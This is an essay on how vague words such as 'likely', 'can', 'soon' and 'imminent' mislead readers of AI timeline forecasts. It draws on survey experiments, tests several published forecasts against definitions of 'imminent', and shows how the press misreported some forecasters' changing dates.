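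Strangely, most people who read "greater than 90%" still gave a lower figure. This may be partly because there are only ten points above 90% and ninety below it, so a careless answer is much more likely to fall below 90% than above it. Many of the wrong answers may also have been close, since the median in the Illinois study was exactly 90% when the text included the numbers.

Budescu also suggested changing the definitions to suit readers. He and his colleagues asked Americans what the phrases meant to them in daily life and used the answers to set new ranges. British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new ranges about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

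These results suggest that vague words hide differences between AI forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance by 2030 and calls it "very unlikely", and another gives it 25% and calls it "unlikely". The Illinois readers' medians for the two phrases were the same, so a typical reader might think both forecasters mean a probability of about a third, which is more than six times the first forecaster's estimate.

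A vaguely described event can add to the confusion. The Illinois volunteers took "likely" to mean a higher probability when the sentence was about the "most extreme hot nights" than when it was about a sea level rise of 4 metres. Budescu and his colleagues think the vagueness of "most extreme" may be one reason, although the sentences differed in other ways. They advise authors to define an event as exactly as possible before attaching a probability to it, which is hard for transformative AI.

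### Words about time

"Soon", "recently" and "imminent" are vague about dates and, in some uses, about probability. None of the experiments above tested these words, so what follows about them is an inference from the results for "likely", "chance" and "possible".

Wallsten's method would suit "soon". Researchers could show people waiting times instead of spinners and ask how well the word describes each one. For AGI, one reader might give "soon" a membership value of 1 for a wait of one year, 0.6 for three years and 0.1 for ten, while another might give 0.8 for ten years. The experiments on probability give good reason to expect that people would differ in this way, and that each person would find the word fits some waits better than others.

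The kind of event probably affects how people interpret words about time even more than words about probability. "Soon" can mean a minute or two for a kettle to boil, or six months for a house move. "Recently" can mean a few minutes ago for a phone call, or thousands of years ago for a geologist describing the end of the last ice age. Listeners seem to start from how long such things usually take, much as the weather forecasters started from how common sprains are.

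Readers have no agreed timescale for interpreting "soon" in a forecast about AI, so two normal readings of the word can differ by decades. Someone who thinks of AGI as the next in a series of product releases may take it to mean a few months, while a historian who compares AGI with the Industrial Revolution may think of thirty years.

Readers should disagree less about the time window for "imminent" than for "soon", because "imminent" implies a shorter wait, but it also implies a probability. Two readers could agree that it means "within two years" and still disagree about whether it requires a 90% chance or only a 30% chance. The weather forecasters' answers also suggest that people will not carry a definition from one field into another. A doctor who uses "imminent" for a fracture within two years may read it differently in an article about AI.

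### Where in the window people expect the event

Giving a date removes some of this vagueness, but readers can still misunderstand a date that marks the end of a period. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2014) studied forecasts that gave the chance of an eruption within a stated time. Readers tended to think an eruption was more likely towards the end of that time than at the beginning.

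Reading "within ten days" as "in about ten days" can be dangerous. Suppose scientists give a 60% chance of an eruption within ten days, and the danger stays the same each day until the volcano erupts. If it hasn't erupted yet, the chance that it will on any given day is 1 − 0.4^(1/10), or about 9%. The eruption therefore has a 9% chance of coming on the first day but only a 4% chance of coming on the tenth, because by then it has more likely than not happened already. The chance is 37% for the first five days and 23% for the last five. Most of the risk comes before the second week, so someone who waits until then to pack may be too late.

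Expecting the event late in the forecast period can be reasonable. If magma is rising and the danger grows every day, the later days may be more dangerous. But the forecast doesn't include that information, so readers should not assume it.

Readers might make the same mistake with a forecast such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2033", expecting AGI in about 2033 and little to worry about until then. The AI safety leaders who gave that median date in February 2026 also gave a 25% chance by 2030, so half of their probability up to 2033 fell in roughly the first four years and half in the last three. The volcano studies were not about AI, though, and a window of several years may feel different from one of several days.

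The wording of a forecast can also change what people do. In a separate experiment, Doyle, McClure and colleagues asked people whether to evacuate a hypothetical town threatened by a volcano. Fewer chose to evacuate when the forecast used words than when it used numbers. These readers, like the IPCC's, may have taken the words to mean a lower probability than the numbers, but their choice does not by itself show what probability they had in mind.

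### What "can" happen

Many predictions about AI use "can", "could" or "possible". These words commit the speaker to very little, since almost anything could happen, but in practice people use them for a particular kind of outcome.

In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) asked participants to complete sentences about a type of laptop battery that lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Participants wrote that the battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, the top of the range, which few batteries reach. Yet in a further experiment, people who read sentences with "can" thought the outcome was probable. Listeners may therefore take "can" as a sign that an outcome is likely when the speaker chose the word because the outcome is extreme.

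In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) describe an earlier study in which participants saw a range of projections for sea level rise. When asked what was "possible", they chose a rise of 45 centimetres, which had a 10% chance. The same participants later estimated the chance of that rise at 50%.

Juanchich and her colleagues used other predictions to test whether these participants might have meant a rise of *up to* 45 centimetres, which would be much more probable than a rise of exactly that amount. Only a minority of people interpreted a predicted value as an upper or lower limit, and those people did not give higher probabilities than the rest.

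The extreme a speaker mentions depends on the listener. In another study, participants named the highest rent a flat might bring in when advising someone who was thinking of renting it out, and the lowest rent on offer when advising someone looking for a flat.

A range of arrival dates also has an early end and a late end. In *How Fast Can You (possibly) Do It*, Løhre and Teigen studied estimates of how long a task takes, where the shortest time is the most impressive result. For AI, the early end is usually the more striking, so a speaker who says that AGI "could" arrive by some year probably has an early year in mind. The invented forecaster who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, with a median of eight years, can truthfully say that it could arrive within three. If her listeners take "could" to mean 50%, as people most often did in the CIA's survey, they will think her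 median is three years.

The word "can" may suggest a higher probability in a warning than in a promise. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkukova and Teigen asked people how common the effects of cosmetics and drugs were. Participants judged the harmful side effects that a product "can" have to be more frequent than its intended benefits. A safety campaigner who writes that AI "can" cause a disaster may therefore convey a higher probability than she intended.

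However, people do not always predict extreme values. When Juanchich and her colleagues let 114 British adults choose both the probability phrase and the number of hours in a prediction about a laptop battery, most predicted a typical battery life, and only about 15% of the usable answers named an extreme one. Participants still overestimated the chance that the battery would last exactly as long as they had predicted. The tendency to name extremes therefore seems to come from particular words, such as "can" and "possible", rather than from a general preference for dramatic predictions.

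In later experiments, participants judged extreme and typical predictions equally correct, but found the typical ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting. A journalist deciding which date to put in a headline has more reason than most people to prefer the more interesting one.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

The experiment closest to the subject of AI timelines gave people specific years rather than vague words. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, whom they divided at random into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read nothing about dates. Everyone then estimated when machines would automate their own and other people's jobs, said how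 worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, report that shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss, and did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any of the study's three forecasts raised concern about unemployment compared with reading none, but did not change policy preferences.

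UC Merced, Menon's university, described the study in *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The article reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about job loss, and the researchers suggest that participants may have found that date more believable than the others. But the article's opening says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result or with the study's abstract.

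These results do not show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones. The effect could be significant for 2060 and not for 2026 even if the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. The groups were also too small to detect slight effects. If they were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly divided, a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The study could therefore have missed an effect of three points, which might matter in politics.

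Participants in the study barely changed their own estimates of when automation would happen, even though the forecast was attributed to experts and named an exact year. This suggests that readers do not simply adopt the date they are given. People who already have a view about their job may discount a date that seems too early, and a vaguer word such as "soon" would be even easier to discount or to interpret to fit what they already believe.

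Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about "imminent". Participants saw a year without a probability, so the results don't show whether "a 20% chance by 2026" would have moved them more than a flat prediction they did not believe. They also read a date about two years away, not the word "imminent", which UC Merced's article uses to describe the 2026 breakthroughs. That word also suggests a threat and a need to act, so it might worry people more than a date does, or make them trust the forecaster less. To test this, the experiment would need another group to read the same forecast with "imminent" in place of the year, then say what year they thought it meant.

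## When would it be true to say that transformative AI is imminent?

A precise definition of "imminent" needs two numbers, a window of H years and a probability threshold p. An event such as transformative AI (TAI) is imminent on a given date if it has not happened yet and has at least probability p of happening within the next H years.

The hypothetical forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within eight could say that AGI is imminent or that it isn't, depending on the definition. It isn't imminent if the word means at least a 25% chance within three years, but it is if the word means at least a 50% chance within ten. Someone who heard both answers might wrongly think she had changed her mind.

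People who call transformative AI imminent rarely give a time window or a probability threshold. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about "imminent artificial superintelligence". Readers can tell that the leaders expect faster progress than the panel, but not whether "imminent" means two years or ten. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". That gives a window of about thirteen months but no probability threshold, since people use "may" for chances as different as 5% and 60%.

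The event is often unclear too. Mowshowitz titled one section of his November round-up of new forecasts "Time Until What?". The round-up includes a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano of a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. An AI takeover is a different event from the arrival of superintelligence, and "potential" again gives no probability.

### Testing three forecasts

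There are no agreed values for H and p, so the table uses three pairs, each applied to a forecast as it stood on the day it was made. An event that passes the one-year test also passes the three-year test, but it could fail the ten-year one. For example, an invention might have a 35% chance of working next year but, if it fails then, take decades.

| Forecast | 35% within 1 year | 25% within 3 years | 50% within 10 years |
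|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AGI (May 2026) | No, under 20% | No, under 20% | No, under 20% |
| Metaculus users, first general AI (July 2026) | No, under 25% | Yes, 25% by March 2028 | Yes, 50% by November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, TED-AI without a deliberate slowdown (November 2026) | Depends on the author | Yes, at least 35% before 2028 | Almost certainly, but the 2027 figures cannot prove it |

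The last row is the hardest to fill in. Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which was then almost fourteen months away. If an author at the bottom of that range spread the 35% evenly over the period, about 31% would fall in the first twelve months, just short of the threshold. For an author at the top, the figure would be about 57%. In the ten-year column, the least confident author would fall below 50% only by giving TED-AI less than a 23% chance of arriving in the nine years after 2027 if it hadn't arrived by then, which would be a strange view for any of them to hold.

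The 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 is conditional on no slowdown. A 30% chance of a slowdown that ruled out TED-AI would reduce it to 35%, and the chance within twelve months would be below the one-year threshold.

Answers to the one-year test can change quickly. In August 2026, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog noted that Kokotajlo had lowered his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%. Three months later, every author gave at least 35%. Answers to the ten-year test have been much steadier. Kokotajlo's median forecasts for AGI, as listed by the AI Futures Project between April 2025 and January 2026, were never more than about five years away, so he could have called AGI imminent in the ten-year sense throughout that period.

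A forecast's median year directly shows whether transformative AI is imminent only if the test uses a 50% probability threshold. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the distribution instead, such as the years by which the probability reaches 20% and 80%. Readers can then try other thresholds too.

### Imminent what?

The three rows concern different events, so the table makes some of the disagreement between the groups look larger or smaller than it is. LEAP's question depends on a vote by the panel, Metaculus's system must have robotic skills, and TED-AI must match top experts at almost everything.

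Whether "general AI" counts as imminent can depend on how it is defined. In July 2026, users answering Metaculus's easier question gave a "weakly general" system a 25% chance of arriving by late September 2026 and a 50% chance by early September 2027. The chance by July 2027 was therefore between the two, and probably above 40%. By the one-year test, the weakly general system was probably imminent, but the system in Metaculus's harder question was not.

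The easier system might not matter much when it came. In a forum discussion, *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, a critic argued that a company could train one model on exactly the tasks Metaculus lists, and that the model need not be good at anything else. A defender of the forecasts replied that Metaculus requires a single unified system, which would have many other abilities. The critic answered that a neural network trained on four tasks is a single system. The defender conceded the point but noted that nobody seemed to have built one.

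None of the rows is a forecast of TAI itself. LEAP's experts came closest, giving AI an average 35% chance of having an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040. This forecast fails the ten-year test because the chance is only 35% even over fourteen years. It doesn't strictly settle the three-year test, but passing that test would require most of the 35% to fall before mid-2029.

Metaculus users have also forecast conditions five years after AGI. Their median forecasts are that the world economy will grow about 7.4% a year, more than double the recent rate, and that about 40% of Americans will be in work, compared with roughly 60% today. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the employment one. Many readers would call such changes transformative, but people who expect AI to multiply growth tenfold would not, so they could accept every date on Metaculus and still deny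 that TAI is imminent.

### How likely is likely enough?

Some people argue for a much lower threshold because the danger is so great. The post that started the forum discussion argued that the deadline for preventing a catastrophe should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, not the median date. It cited an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, interpreted it as giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, and called the situation an emergency.

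In a related argument, 80,000 Hours says that if 30% of experts think your plane will explode and 70% think it won't, the lack of consensus is no reason to do nothing. In general, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event, multiplied by the harm that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm, it is worth doing at any probability above 2%.

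These reasons justify acting on a small probability, but not calling the event imminent. A traveller could sensibly refuse to board because of a 2% risk of an explosion without believing that one was about to happen. If the probability required to call an event imminent fell as the harm rose, two people with identical forecasts could also disagree about whether AGI was imminent just because one feared it more.

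Other disagreements would remain whatever the threshold for "imminent". One commenter in the same discussion put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. The commenter and the post's author disagree about AI itself, and a shared definition of "imminent" would make that clearer.

### Counting the time needed to prepare

"Imminent" can also mean that this is the last chance to respond. In that sense, H is the time that preparation takes. Suppose a forecaster's median for TAI is 2045 and the world needs twenty years to prepare. At the end of 2026, that window runs to the end of 2046, which is past her median, so TAI is imminent at a threshold of 50%. If preparation takes only fifteen years, the window ends in 2041, and TAI is not imminent yet.

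The computer scientist Stuart Russell has an analogy that fits this reading, in which humanity receives an email from a more advanced species: "People of Earth: We will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." A visit in fifty years is not imminent in everyday speech, however certain it is, but if getting ready takes fifty years, people have to start on the day the email arrives.

The same calculation can be applied to the published forecasts. LEAP's experts give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2042 and a 50% chance by about 2057. Counting from the end of 2026, AGI is imminent by their forecast at the 25% threshold if preparation takes at least about sixteen years, and at the 50% threshold if it takes at least about thirty-one. For Metaculus users, the corresponding preparation times are a little over one year and about four years.

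The same forecast can make AGI imminent for one purpose and not for another, because some preparations take longer than others. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A few companies could stop training new models within weeks if they agreed to, but governments might need five years to negotiate an agreement with inspections. By Metaculus's forecast, AGI is more likely than not to arrive before such an agreement is ready.

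The deadline for preparing may also come before the event in the forecast. In the 10% argument, the most relevant milestone was AI that could do AI research as well as the best companies' staff, but anyone who waited to see this happen might already have passed the point of no return. If that point comes two years before TAI, preparations that take twenty years must start twenty-two years before TAI. For the forecaster with a median of 2045, the start date was 2023.

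One objection is that this reading makes "imminent" mean only "important". Preparing for almost any great change takes decades if the preparation is thorough enough, so almost any great change would be imminent. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control advanced AI, so people could also choose whatever preparation time gave the answer they wanted. If the problem has no solution, no amount of time is enough to prepare, and transformative AI would have been imminent even in 1950.

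Defining "imminent" by preparation time does not make it mean only "important", because importance and preparation time are separate. If the world could prepare for AGI in three years, AGI would not be imminent at a 25% threshold on the LEAP experts' forecast, though it would matter just as much. A claim that AGI is imminent can therefore be false, and people can check it if the speaker names the preparation and says how long it takes. However, the word would then mean "urgent", and most listeners would still hear a claim about the date. A speaker who means that work must start now can avoid this confusion by saying so, as Lifland and colleagues did when they called a pause "incredibly urgent" and gave their probabilities separately.

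### "Still not imminent" in 2030

An April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI, and that AGI "will still not be imminent". The post did not define "imminent", and one critic wrote that he wasn't sure what the author meant by it.

The author's other remarks suggest a window of about five years. She contrasted experts who expected AGI in 50 or 100 years with people who expected it in 5 or 10, and argued that financial markets were not pricing in AGI within five years. In the comments, she hoped that if there was no AGI in five years, some people would ask why they had believed it was imminent.

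Later that year, in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Soon afterwards, she put the chance before the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000. On those figures, AGI will not be imminent in 2030 over a five-year window, at any sensible probability threshold. The figures do not settle whether it will be imminent over longer windows, because she also wrote that nobody knows when the missing research will succeed. She has one series of posts with "imminent AGI" in its title and another with "near-term AGI", so she may not distinguish sharply between the two terms.

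If "imminent" covered a longer period, even some of the sceptics she relied on might disagree with her. The critic who asked about the word pointed out that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from 2025 is 2035, only five years after her date. François Chollet, another sceptic, gave a range of 2038 to 2048, which overlaps with a ten-year window starting in 2030.

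Some of her reasons have also become weaker. The post cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve, on which the best AI models then scored under 5%. By July 2026, Metaculus users expected the highest score before 2027 to be about 96.5%. Bouchard had said that solving the puzzles would be only a step towards AGI, but that failing to solve them for several years would show slow progress. In her November essay, she asked why no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. Todd says AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than a year later.

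### The chance that remains after 2029

The forum prediction combines two claims. One is that AGI will not have arrived by 1 January 2030. The other concerns the chance of AGI soon after that date, given that it has not arrived. If F(t) is the cumulative probability by year t, the chance of arrival in the H years after the start of 2030 is

(F(2030 + H) − F(2030)) ÷ (1 − F(2030)).

The numerator is the probability that AGI arrives within the window. Dividing by 1 − F(2030) rescales it to account for AGI not having arrived by 2030.

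LEAP's experts give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. They did not publish a figure for 2030, so we assume 5% here. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the chance that it arrives in the next nine years is then (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. Assuming zero for 2030 would raise this to 20%, and assuming 10% would lower it to 11%. Extending the window to 2050, still assuming 5%, gives (0.40 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, or about 37%. So a typical LEAP expert would agree with both of Bouchard's claims while giving AGI an 80% chance this century.

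By the ten-year test, Metaculus users' forecasts imply that AGI will be imminent on 1 January 2030 if it has not already arrived. They put the chance of AGI at 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036, so their chance for 1 January 2030 must be below 50%. If it is 42%, there is a 58% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. In that case, the chance that it arrives by October 2036, less than seven years later, is (0.75 − 0.42) ÷ 0.58, or about 57%. Any starting figure below 50% gives an answer above 50%.

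The formula assumes that forecasters learn nothing by 2030 except that AGI has not arrived. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a way to estimate how much that fact alone should change a forecast. The method treats each year of AI research as a trial and starts with a guessed chance of success in the first year. In its simplest version, if the guess is 1 in 300 and n years have passed without success, the chance for the next year is 1 in (300 + n). Counting from 1956, that chance would fall from 1 in 371 at the start of 2027 to 1 in 374 at the start of 2030. Three more years without AGI would hardly change the forecast, although the result depends heavily on the first guess.

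The reason that AGI had not arrived would matter far more. One of Bouchard's critics, who was campaigning for a worldwide halt to development, thought that such a halt would be the most likely reason. Suppose governments stopped development in 2028, when AGI seemed a year or two away. If in 2030 the halt had a 40% chance of ending soon, and AGI then had an 80% chance of arriving within three years, the overall chance would be 32%, and AGI would be imminent by the three-year test. If progress had stalled without a halt, the chance might be 5%. Bouchard would be right about the date in both cases, but he would be right about imminence only if progress had stalled without a halt.

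### Who could judge the claim in 2030?

People need to agree on a definition of AGI before they can judge whether it exists. Bouchard's definition requires learning quickly from very little new data, so she might deny that a system is AGI even if it outperforms professionals at their jobs. LEAP's panel could vote using its own definition, but *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that began in 2025. For a vote after it ends, the Forecasting Research Institute would have to extend the survey or bring the panel back.

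Judging whether AGI is imminent is harder, because later events cannot settle it. If AGI arrived in 2032, it might have been imminent in 2030, or it might have had only a 3% chance of arriving by then. A fair judge would need forecasts made on or near 1 January 2030, and both sides would need to have agreed beforehand on the event, the window, the threshold and whose forecasts to use. Agreeing on whose forecasts to use would be difficult with Bouchard, who has written that she does not want to move her own forecast towards anyone else's.

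Another option is to agree on signs that AGI is close. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* tracks a bet by Matthew Barnett and a colleague that no more than one of several such signs would appear by 1 January 2030. The signs include a score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent. Traders later gave the pair a 1.9% chance of winning.

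Anyone can check a test score without deciding what AGI is, but a list of milestones can still leave questions open. One person who wanted to accept Barnett's offer asked to cancel the bet if the leading companies deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether the months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4 before its release would count. For Bouchard's prediction, the two sides would also need to agree on how many of the listed events could happen before AGI counted as less than five years away.

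## How has loose wording changed what AI forecasts were taken to say?

Journalists and readers have often taken AI forecasts to be more certain than the forecasters intended, or to be about a different event. The forecasters' own wording usually made the mistake easy.

### A title with a year in it

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to overtake people at all cognitive work, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when they started writing, and he moved it to 2028 before they finished. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning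 that events had roughly a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly.

Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the title *AI 2027* made readers focus on dates more than the authors had expected. Some fixated on exactly 2027, and others were annoyed if it wasn't the authors' median. Ord writes in *Broad Timelines* that academics might hope people will read a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

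The scenario itself added to the confusion. One note describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans during 2027, and calls this "roughly our median guess". The phrase probably refers to how long that progress takes, because the note adds that it could be up to five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily take it as the median date. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a plain statement that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later.

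Even people who followed the project closely confused "mode" with "median". In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one reader wrote that the authors had repeatedly called the scenario faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median.

"Most likely" is also ambiguous for a story, because a story built from the most likely step each month does not necessarily end in the most likely year. Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome for the next month would never include the event, yet it has about a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97^24).

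A subtitle could have prevented most of the misreadings: "A fast scenario. 2027 is our likeliest single year, but AGI will probably take longer."

### From 2027 to "2034"

*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published on 12 October 2026, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2034 in January. Later, the article gives 2034 as the approximate date for superintelligence and the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously. TechCentral.ie also gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. Voss's headline applied that date to AGI, an easier milestone that should come sooner.

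The story goes back to press coverage of the AI Futures Model, which the group had just released. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification on its own site, naming the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and several other outlets. It listed three kinds of error:

- implying that the authors had been confident AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027;
- comparing the authors' old most likely year with a new median, or with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median;
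- presenting the model's default result as Kokotajlo's view, when the website had calculated it from Lifland's inputs.

The clarification does not say where 2034 came from. But the second and third errors probably explain why newspapers reported it as Kokotajlo's new date, even though his actual forecasts had moved much less.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's report of Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |
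| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Kokotajlo's most likely year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year later |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |

The newspapers correctly reported that both men had moved their dates later, but readers came away thinking the two had changed their minds much more than they had. A copy of the AI Futures Project's post lists the *Washington Post* headline as "The world has a few more years". The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which reposts part of the *Guardian* article, mentions growing doubts about "the imminence of AGI". At the time, Kokotajlo's median was just under five years away.

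The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison "tricky" because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. The group had stated on the website whose inputs it was using, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's because he is the author journalists know. In the comments on the clarification, one author said they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied any mistake in its article.

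The story was wrong, and by October it was also out of date. Kokotajlo had moved his dates earlier twice, in the spring and in August. Four weeks after Voss's article, Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later.

An accurate report in January could have read: "Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work has moved from 2028 to the end of 2030." That sentence includes the person, the statistic and the milestone. Voss's headline misstated or omitted two of the three.

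### "As soon as next year"

In November 2026, Defense One published an article by Croxton whose headline included the claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline could mislead readers without being wrong, because "as soon as" gives only the early end of a range.

In January 2026, Kokotajlo estimated about a 10% chance that AI matching top experts would arrive within a year. In November, he and his colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028. A journalist could truthfully have written "as soon as next year" both times, and readers could not have told from that phrase how far the forecasts had moved. Anyone who took it to mean "next year" would have been overconfident both times, but far more so in January.

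The headline was also about superintelligence, for which the AI Futures Project has a higher standard. Lifland told AXRP that a superintelligence must be twice as far ahead of the best human as the best human is ahead of the median one. The chance of superintelligence arriving in 2027 therefore cannot be higher than the chance of AI that beats top experts arriving that year.

Forecasters' own headlines can also omit important qualifications. The title of the November update by Lifland and colleagues ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It leaves out both the odds and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause, so someone who had read only the title would count a successful pause as a failed prediction.

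Croxton's headline could be "Forecasters give expert-level AI a 35–65% chance before 2028", which is about the same length. The article's first sentence could add "if companies and governments do not slow it down".

### Hassabis's "soon"

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said of AGI, "It's soon. I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported from a *Wall Street Journal* profile that he meant two to three years. Readers could have taken "soon" alone to mean next spring or the 2040s, but the reported window shows that he expected AGI between about October 2028 and October 2029.

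It is harder to tell how much nearer his forecast had moved. According to the profile, earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. If he said so in January, he meant January 2029 to January 2031. By October, the early end of his range had moved only three months earlier, and the late end fifteen months earlier. Most of the apparent change at the early end, from three years to two, was due to time passing. Kanchwala adds that other outlets give different figures for the earlier forecasts, so this comparison is uncertain.

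Forecasts given in years from now, rather than in calendar years, are also hard to compare. Kanchwala mentions that Dario Amodei gave the same window as Hassabis, two to three years, for AI that would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything. But Amodei was speaking in January 2025, so his window ran from January 2027 to January 2028, almost two years earlier than Hassabis's.

Hassabis was clearer than most about the event. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But the report gives no probability. He might have said "I think there's a 60% chance that an AI will pass the Einstein Test by the end of 2029", with whatever figure he believed.

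### "AGI 2027"

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual review of the field and grades his predictions a year later. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists some that came true, such as NVIDIA's failure to buy the chip designer Arm. The last of his nine new predictions reads in full "AGI 2027".

Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Graded?") that the prediction has no definition. Benaich is stricter than many forecasters about grading. He marked two of the previous year's ten predictions as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. He grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, not just the easiest, but that rule doesn't help with a prediction that has no conditions.

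Whether the prediction counts as correct could depend entirely on the definition of AGI Benaich picks afterwards. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the best AI already counted as AGI. By that standard, the prediction had come true eight months before Benaich made it. By the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. The deadline is unclear too, because the predictions are meant to cover the next twelve months, which end in October 2027. A system that arrived that November would fall within 2027 but outside those twelve months.

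Readers had no more exact wording to repeat. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary for Korean programmers, has "AGI 2027" in its title.

Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also vague, but Amodei had published fuller descriptions of what he meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* used them to turn the prediction into a claim that events could prove or disprove, then worked out what would have to happen along the way. Its author thought the prediction unlikely to come true, but gave Anthropic some credit for making one at all. Benaich's prediction likewise needed a definition (such as the Forecasting Research Institute's), a date (31 December 2027) and a probability before he published it.

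### How "long" became short

The meanings of "short" and "long" have changed in discussions of AI timelines. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that claiming human-level AI might arrive at any time before 2050 was once bold. In *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue for a chance of just over 10% by 2036. According to a summary of Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, both industry leaders and traditional sceptics were giving dates three to twenty years away by April 2025.

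According to Ord, people with "short" timelines before ChatGPT meant 10 to 20 years, and people with "long" ones saw no sign of AGI in the next 30. Now "short" means within about five years, and many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. Someone who expected AGI in 2036 would therefore have had short timelines in 2016 but long ones in 2025.

A minister who hears that a respected scientist has "long timelines" may picture the 2060s and put off preparing, even though the scientist means 2038. One reader of Toner's newsletter thought AI companies had an incentive to encourage this, because a long timeline lets them postpone safety testing and regulation.

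Toner's range of three to twenty years does not cover every forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, 24 years away, even assuming that AGI arrives this century. The label now covers forecasts more than a decade apart, so it is even less informative, and a stated median such as "median 2038" would be just as short.

### Should forecasters lead with the year of a 10% chance?

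The forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) proposes setting the deadline for preventing a catastrophe at the year when the chance of AGI reaches 10%. It also proposes that forecasters put that year, which it estimates to be 2026, in the headline instead of the median.

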